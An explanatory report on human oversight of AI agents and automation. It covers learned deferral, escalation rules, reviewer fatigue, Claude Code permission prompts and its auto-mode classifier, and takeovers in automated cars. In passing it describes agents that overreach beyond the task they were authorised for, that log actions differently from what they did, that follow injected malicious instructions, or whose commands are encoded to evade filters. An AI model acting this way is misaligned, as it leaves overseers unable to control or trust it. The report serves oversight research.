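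"Learning to defer" means training a system to make this comparison. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who objected that the reject option ignores how well the person performs. They trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, with a training objective that counted the person's errors as well as the program's. In its simplest form, this objective adds 1 for each wrong decision, whether the person or the program made it. The ideal rule then gives a case to the person when the person is more likely than the program to be right.

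This objective is hard to optimise directly, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that the substitute Madras and colleagues used was inconsistent, meaning it could lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data, and proposed a consistent one. They also argued that the classifier should specialise in the cases it will keep, since its errors on the others don't matter. Alves and colleagues think this is risky in practice, because if reviewers are absent, the classifier has to decide cases it did not learn to handle.

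Learning to defer also needs records of human decisions. According to Alves and colleagues, the main methods for teams of experts assume that every expert has judged every training case. Organisations often have only one person's decision on each case, and collecting the rest may cost too much.

Kiyani and colleagues propose a method for software agents based on a similar principle. They prove that, for any chosen limit on missed support, an agent makes the fewest requests if it asks whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold. They tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database queries. The model requested support far less often with the method than when it decided for itself, and its rate of missed support was comparable or lower.

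### Learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds compared

A deferral rule learned from past cases may fail when new cases look different. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the eye's nerve fibres. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer an image when estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

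Wundram and Baumgartner gradually increased the share of deferred images and measured the program's accuracy on the images it kept. If a method defers the right images, this accuracy should rise. Only about 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, so a program that labelled every eye healthy would have been right about 97% of the time. They therefore averaged the program's accuracy on diseased eyes with its accuracy on healthy ones.

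On images like those in training, both learned methods improved as they deferred more, until one began to get worse at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. Small changes to the penalty setting greatly changed how often they deferred. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more images, including the simplest, which used the program's own predicted probability. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, got steadily worse. It repeats a prediction with random parts of the model switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The uncertainty methods were also overconfident, and a slight change in threshold could make a program defer all images instead of some.

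To create unfamiliar conditions, Wundram and Baumgartner blurred the test images or added random noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, one learned method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly, and only two uncertainty methods still worked as intended. One produced uncertainty values so small that setting a threshold was impractical. The other, SWAG, samples several versions of one trained model and measures how much they disagree. On photographs from a different camera, none of the programs could detect glaucoma acceptably, so comparing their deferral rules would have been meaningless.

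These results favour a well-chosen uncertainty threshold where conditions may change, but they come from only two learned methods and one main set of images. The comparison also measured performance only on the images that the program kept, so it could not test whether a doctor would have done better on the deferred ones. That possible improvement is the main reason for learning to defer.

### Rules that ignore confidence

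For some actions, the loss from an error is so large that no realistic confidence score justifies skipping review. Suppose that wrongly deleting a customer database would cost $2 million. If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, the agent should ask for one whenever the chance of error is above 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. No company deletes enough databases to check whether a confidence score is accurate at that level, so it is simpler to require approval for every deletion.

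Designers can apply the same reasoning to other irreversible or costly actions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft technical standard from Brightbeam AI, gives the example of a customer support agent that proposes a refund credit above a set limit, which triggers a human review. The reviewer changes the amount to one that exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to take part in the decision. The second limit restrains the first reviewer as well as the agent. The example shows how such rules work but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent.

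A third kind of rule covers actions outside the agent's assigned task. An agent told to repair a failing software test may be right that changing a setting on the company's live website would help, but its confidence that the change will work is not evidence that anyone has authorised it. A rule requiring approval for any change outside the test folder would stop the agent from making this one without approval, even if its technical judgement were perfect.

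These rules therefore catch errors and overreach by a confident agent, which a confidence threshold misses. They would also stop an agent that confidently follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, if the instruction leads to an action on the list.

Deciding what belongs on the list can be difficult. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents 125 possible actions by coding agents, including many chosen because they are hard to judge. One command deletes a folder of downloaded software packages, which looks alarming but is harmless because the agent can download them again. Another discards work that may exist nowhere else. Some dangerous commands are encoded to evade a filter that searches for their usual text. A rule based on a command's wording will stop the harmless deletion and miss the encoded commands, so it is safer to restrict which files and accounts the agent can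 change.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model stand in for human reviewers and label the actions in three roles. It labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe in the "cautious" role and 87 in the "pragmatic" role. An organisation has to set a policy on which actions count as risky before it can write the rule.

Making an action reversible can be better than asking for approval. If the company keeps deleted databases for 30 days, a wrong deletion might cost $2,000 instead of $2 million, and the threshold for asking rises to 1.25%. The agent can then delete most databases without a review, which gives reviewers more time for actions that nobody can undo.

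### Asking a stronger model

An agent can also escalate to a more capable model, which doesn't use up a person's time. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small model operates a computer and hands the task to Claude Opus 5 when its internal activity looks more like recordings from its past failures than from its past successes. The small model then checks on Opus every three steps. If the same comparison indicates a problem, the system discards Opus's planned action and makes it reconsider.

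On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, one version of this arrangement completed 73.7% of tasks and cost 19% less than Opus alone, which completed 72.9%. The success rate was about nine percentage points lower when tasks were handed over at random for the same total cost, so the signal identified tasks where help was useful.

A stronger model can replace a person when the question is how to do something. It can't approve a payment that only a manager may approve, and it may lack information about whether a traveller would accept a night in an airport. It may also make the same mistakes as the weaker model if the two were trained on similar data.

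### Reviewers' time

An escalation rule creates review work, and someone must have time to do it. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and escalates 10% of them, and each review takes two minutes. The reviews would take 200 minutes every hour, which is more than three people could do even without breaks or interruptions.

Three reviewers together have 180 minutes of review time per hour, enough for 90 cases. The queue grows by ten cases an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 80 are waiting and a new request waits about 53 minutes. A fourth reviewer would provide enough time on average, but queues would still form when requests arrived in surges, as they can with robotaxis.

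An escalation rule should take account of how many cases the team can review. If 150 payments an hour are risky enough to justify a review but the team can check only 90, the system should send the 90 for which a review would prevent the greatest expected loss. The organisation must also decide whether the other 60 wait, are blocked or go ahead. Letting them go ahead when nobody answers moves the reviewers from in the loop (approving each payment) to on the loop (monitoring payments and intervening if needed) when they are too busy to monitor.

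Sending every case to the best reviewer isn't possible either. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system gives Ana case 1 because she is better at it than Ben, Ben gets case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If they swap cases, it is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

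Alves and colleagues designed a method called DeCCaF to find such assignments. One model estimates the right answer for each case, and another estimates how likely each expert is to be correct on it. A solver then distributes a whole batch of cases to reduce the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The organisation can change these capacities from day to day without retraining the models, for example when an analyst is on leave. The method needs only one expert's decision on each past case.

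The tests of DeCCaF used simulated bank-account applications and nine simulated fraud analysts, in six scenarios with different error costs and alert volumes. With the cost of a missed fraud set at 1, the average cost of errors per 100 alerts in one scenario was 4.58 when the classifier decided alone, 4.0 when the system assigned alerts at random, 3.63 when each alert went to the best decision-maker with capacity left, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF did significantly better than the alternatives in five scenarios, but in the sixth it was not clearly better than random assignment.

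In a real workplace, this kind of assignment could be unfair to staff. If the system gives the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate rises and the others' may fall. Alves and colleagues suggest assigning some cases at random, which lets managers compare analysts fairly and provides data to retrain the system.

### Fatigue

DeCCaF limits the number of cases each person receives but assumes that the last case is no harder for them than the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It gives the example of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50.

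The FALCON method counts the cases it has sent to the human reviewer during a session, and uses that count and the case itself to decide who gets the next one. It may send a hard image to a fresh reviewer but let the program classify an equally hard one later, when the reviewer is tired and would probably do worse. FALCON learns by trial and error across many simulated sessions, in which the simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls, slowly at first and then quickly, until it levels off at a minimum. Designers can set upper and lower limits on the share of cases FALCON defers to the reviewer.

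Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing methods on four sets of images, using a score that averages accuracy over every possible division of work between the person and the program. FALCON scored 74.0 on the largest set, compared with 71.0 for the best existing method, and led by about 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three. In further tests on the largest set, its lead was 0.8 points when the simulated person barely tired and 5 points when the person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

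FALCON also did best with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. But no person classified any images in that test either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people tire in different ways and that their model counts every case as equally tiring. The simulated reviewer also recovers only between sessions, so the results can't show how much a short break would help.

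### Why escalating everything can be less safe

Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue affects the approval of agents' actions. A program gave each of the 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100, allowed those below a threshold and escalated the rest. Turan set a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval and 1 for escalating a safe one. When the reviewer never made mistakes, escalating almost every action gave the lowest penalty.

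In the fatigue simulation, the reviewer made no errors up to a set number of reviews. Reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan repeated the simulation for three reviewers who began to tire at different points. For each reviewer, the table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, and the share of dangerous actions that got through at that rate and with full escalation.

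| Reviews before fatigue | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating 64% to 72% of actions. The extra reviews covered lower-risk actions and left the simulated reviewer too tired to recognise some of the dangerous ones. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve, was the only person to label the actions, and tested no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed curve. The simulation shows how more escalation could make a system less safe, but it is not evidence that 64% or 72% is the right rate for any real team.

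An attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews. A system that escalated 88% of routine actions approved the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, while a system that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, both approved the malicious action roughly 80% of the time.

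The simulated program could only allow an action or send it to one reviewer, so the only way to reduce the reviewer's workload was to let more actions through unchecked. A real organisation can also block some actions automatically, slow the agent down or add reviewers. In the simulation, raising the number of cases a reviewer could handle before tiring from 25 to 50 reduced the danger let through at the safest rate from 42% to 22%, a larger improvement than a better threshold produced at either capacity.

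## Approving the actions of software agents

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires. Most evidence about real reviewers comes from programming, where developers let agents edit files and run commands on their computers. Much of it concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which has published figures on how users supervise the agent.

### From proposal to execution

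Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and developers keep branches both on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this example, adapted from an incident inside the company. With approval prompts switched on, the action goes through four steps:

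1. The model writes a command. In the example, it lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names and writes a command to delete them.
2. The harness compares the command with the user's permission settings. If a setting allows the command, the harness runs it at once.
3. If no setting allows it, the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt. The developer can allow the command once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse.
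4. If the developer allows the command, the harness runs it and returns the output to the model. If the developer refuses, the model may look for another way to finish the task.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default settings at first required approval for every file change and every shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code also needed permission to read files outside the folder where it started.

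The developer sees the command and any file it names. To judge the branch deletion, they would have to work out which branches match the pattern. The command doesn't show whether a colleague still needs one of them or whether a copy exists elsewhere. It also looks the same whether the model is following the developer's request or a malicious instruction in a file it has just read.

An agent's description of its own action can also be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the actions an agent listed and those it took. One agent logged that it had clicked 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

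Even with the relevant facts, people can find it hard to tell whether an action is authorised. In a test reported in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent was authorised to make each of 106 changes in simulated office work. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. For the other 78, the majority answer matched the benchmark's in 72 cases.

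Many commands run without an approval prompt because users have switched prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking. One common type of rule allows any Python program, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

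### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that without blanket permission, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

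Respondents also said they adjust their attention to the risk. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If they all did this reliably, most dangerous commands would get a proper review, even from people who approve routine ones without checking.

People are poor judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports preliminary interviews with 12 people who could describe times when they had supervised an AI system less closely, but might not have noticed it at the time. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. The best evidence of actual behaviour comes from usage records and experiments.

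### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to study how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured this per "turn", the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

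The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment. The tests of incomplete instructions also showed that an agent can ask many questions without asking about the missing information that matters.

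Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. A new user reviews each action beforehand and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Software suits this approach because a developer can test code and compare versions before releasing it. Anthropic therefore concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

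The same figures can also mean that people have stopped supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening, and a log without interventions doesn't show whether anyone was watching. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic itself mentions.

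The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but Anthropic didn't measure how many did, or how many harmful actions went ahead uninterrupted.

Both interpretations are probably right about some users. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Many wait for the result instead, which is a weaker check than it may seem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Such tests would not normally reveal that the agent had deleted a colleague's branch.

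### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured whether people detect dangerous commands in approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

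Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. This is the low detection rate in the earlier payment example, where it made reviewing more expensive than not reviewing. An automated classifier, which judges actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
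|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check (right-hand column). Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Running both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

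Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the fatigue models, except that testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, part of the drop could come from careless testers, who may click through more prompts in the same time.

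### Single actions and whole plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's interpretation that many users click without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous. To measure how often reviewers miss dangerous actions, researchers have to know which actions were dangerous, as they did in the experiment.

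Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. People who approve almost every command are therefore willing to refuse the agent in other circumstances. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language, and concern something on which users usually have an opinion.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the last point. A model classified each decision in about 400,000 sessions as the person's or the agent's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. An approval prompt for a command therefore concerns the part of the work that people have mostly delegated.

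However, developers may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as wanting a different design or changing their minds. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a harmful step. A sensible plan to tidy up a project could also lead to the branch deletion, because the agent might choose that step only after it had begun.

### Testing the evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people trust it to run without prompts. In the post reporting the experiment, it also advertises that business customers who use the classifier submit about 25% more code changes. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a small bias to explain. But no outside group has repeated the experiment, and whoever selects the dangerous commands strongly influences both rates.

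The testers also had much less reason to stop than a developer who sees a command to delete their own company's database. The code was not theirs, a mistake would not hurt a colleague, and they could reasonably assume that the study environment contained nothing valuable. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made some of them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore best treated as an estimate for people doing routine work on code they don't care about.

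An independent experiment found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. People who reviewed each action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. When an automated reviewer was also involved, participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about.

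The difference may be due to how often the participants saw a bad action. In the simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. If this explanation is right, people will be worst at catching bad actions by the most reliable agents, much as Bainbridge argued about operators of automated plants. But the tasks and commands also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't confirm it.

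A third group in the independent experiment wrote four standing rules before the day began and saw prompts only when those rules required one. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions in those prompts. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who reviewed every action. The high approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules made anyone careless, because the rules determined which actions the group saw. Still, it is evidence against the hope that people will pay close attention to prompts they have asked for.

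Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

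This is an observational comparison, since users chose their own mode. Developers who work on live systems may prefer manual approval because their mistakes can do more damage. That would produce more serious harm in that group regardless of what the prompts did. Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the rate of harm depends on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions. The safety systems flag 100 manual sessions, six of them harmful, and 400 classifier sessions, ten of them harmful. The rate among flagged sessions is 6% for manual approval and 2.5% for the classifier, even though the classifier had more harmful sessions in total.

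Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the classifier on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without such a safeguard, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of this result. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

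### Checking at intervals

A person can check an agent's work partway through, rather than approving every command or looking only at the finished work. In a study presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou and colleagues calculated when an agent should pause for such a check. Their model compares the time a check takes with the time it is likely to save. If the person finds an error, they must trace it to the first wrong step and correct it, and the agent must redo everything from there.

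In one task, an agent fills an online shopping cart in eight steps, each taking 20 seconds and having an 87.5% chance of success. It completes all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds.

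Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. With intermediate checks, tasks took about 29% less time when the agent's error came early and about 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late.

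These results measure time rather than safety. The model assumes that a person who checks a step always recognises an error in it, and participants had good reason to expect errors because they encountered one in six of their seven trials. The times also do not account for irreversible harm, such as the agent sending a confidential file before the first check.

### Replacing most prompts with a classifier

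Anthropic responded to careless approval by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In "auto mode", the agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can inspect and reverse edits with version control. Users can allow further actions in their settings, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any command through. All other actions, including most shell commands and anything that affects files outside the project, go to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

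The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since these could contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

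The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about the actions that the first flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
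| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also releases some actions that the first stage rightly stopped. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 cases, so one miss more or fewer would change it by two percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they attribute to the different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figures.

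When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without evading the block. The user normally gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, although the agent can also choose to ask. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the harness ends the run instead.

This rule defers to the user when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions, while the rules in the previous section respond to doubt or to the type of action. It keeps prompts rare, which may help people take them seriously. But if the classifier allows a dangerous action, no one is asked to approve it. Suppose an agent makes up to three dangerous attempts in a row and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 17%. The chance that at least one goes through before the user gets a prompt is 1 − 0.83<sup>3</sup>, or about 43%. Most blocked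 agents presumably look for something safer, so this case is worse than typical.

### Whether a person is still in control

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many users' role in overseeing the agent therefore changed without any decision on their part.

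In Baum and Laux's terms, a developer who approves each command is in the loop, but one who uses auto mode is on the loop at best, and only while watching. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. The engineers can still reject the code, but by then it is too late to prevent anything else the agents did.

This is arguably human control because people keep the decisions they actually think about. They set the goal, reject plans they dislike, choose which folders and services the agent may use, and decide whether to accept the result. The classifier also compares each action with the user's own words, so the system responds to that person's reasons to some extent. The approval prompts that the classifier replaces gave people a formal veto, which the testers seldom used when it mattered.

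An objection to auto mode is that no person judges most individual actions, and the user may not know what the classifier misses. A developer who believes the classifier stops everything dangerous is not in a good position to answer for what it lets through. Requiring the developer to approve each action did not assign responsibility fairly either, because it could make the developer a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. With auto mode, more of the responsibility plausibly belongs to Anthropic, which wrote the criteria and chose the default.

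The classifier is probably the better safeguard for routine commands in a project that developers can restore, even if its real advantage is much smaller than the experiment suggests. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

This advice depends on the user knowing in advance when a session will become dangerous. In one of Anthropic's own long-running sessions, the classifier blocked the agent from stopping processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. A developer who had started that session with a modest request might have had no reason to switch to manual review. Anthropic's "hard deny" rules are more dependable because they don't require foresight during the session. An organisation can list actions the classifier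 must never approve, such as sending code to an outside server, and a person who wants one of them done must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

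## Handing control to a person in real time

When a self-driving car hands control to its driver on a motorway, it keeps moving while the driver looks up, so the time the driver needs to respond adds to the danger. A coding agent can instead wait at an approval prompt until its user returns.

### The steps of a handover

A handover begins when the system detects that it has reached a limit, such as roadworks that its software can't interpret. It then alerts the person, who has to stop what they were doing, work out what is happening around them, choose a response and act.

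Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. The times in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the problem and sounds an alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver looks up and takes the wheel | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| The driver works out what is wrong | 3 s | 90 m |
| The driver decides to brake and presses the pedal | 1 s | 30 m |
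| The car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |

The car needs 255 metres to stop but has only 200. Braking starts with 20 metres left, so the car hits the lorry at about 26 m/s, only slightly slower than before. If it had started braking by itself when it sounded the alert, it would have stopped after 90 metres. Handovers are therefore better suited to limits that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, than to emergencies.

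### How quickly drivers take over

At level 2 of the car industry's automation scale, the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions and must reach a safe stop by itself if something fails.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of automation at level 2 or higher. Takeover time usually runs from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, until the driver starts to brake or steer. The average was about 2.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel 81 metres. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or looking away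 from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers also reacted faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. In ordinary use, a driver may go months without one, so reaction times in a first real emergency will probably be longer than the experimental averages.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. The meta-analysis found that times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation of these results, Martens and Zhang noted that some individuals could have taken much longer than the average and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes eight seconds to take over travels 240 metres in that time, and a system designed for the average driver does not protect them.

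Martens and Zhang also pointed out that the meta-analysis did not cover how well people drove after taking over. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) examined this using 753 takeovers in driving simulators, then tested its models on 729 more from five other experiments. The models predicted takeover time and crash probability accurately, but braking only moderately well. The time available, traffic density and practice strongly affected performance, while what the driver had been doing beforehand explained little of the variation. This suggests that a longer warning would help more than a ban on particular distractions, although people in a simulator know they can't be hurt.

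A driver can take over quickly and still control the car poorly. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of level 2 and 3 automation, alerts were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter and head-up displays with times about 15% shorter. Heavier traffic was also associated with faster takeovers, but it gives drivers more vehicles to track and less room for a mistake. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, found that trust, fatigue and alcohol affected control of the car after the takeover. It also identified "silent failures", in which the automation stops working properly without an alert, as a significant influence on takeover time.

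### When the driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. UNECE, the UN economic commission that publishes the regulation, describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. UNECE says the car must also switch off any built-in display the driver was using for something else.

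The warning must become more intense within four seconds and include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car must start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began unless a severe failure requires it to act at once. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², unless the driver takes over first.

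At 30 m/s, a car that keeps its speed for those ten seconds covers 300 metres, then another 112.5 metres while braking to a stop. The rule works only if the car can still drive safely for about 400 metres after signalling the driver to take over. The rule cannot protect against an obstacle that appears suddenly, so the regulation separately requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

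The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimum risk manoeuvre. Lane changes matter because if the driver does not take over, stopping in a fast lane protects the passengers but forces other drivers to avoid the car.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, published *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic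 protections. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls.

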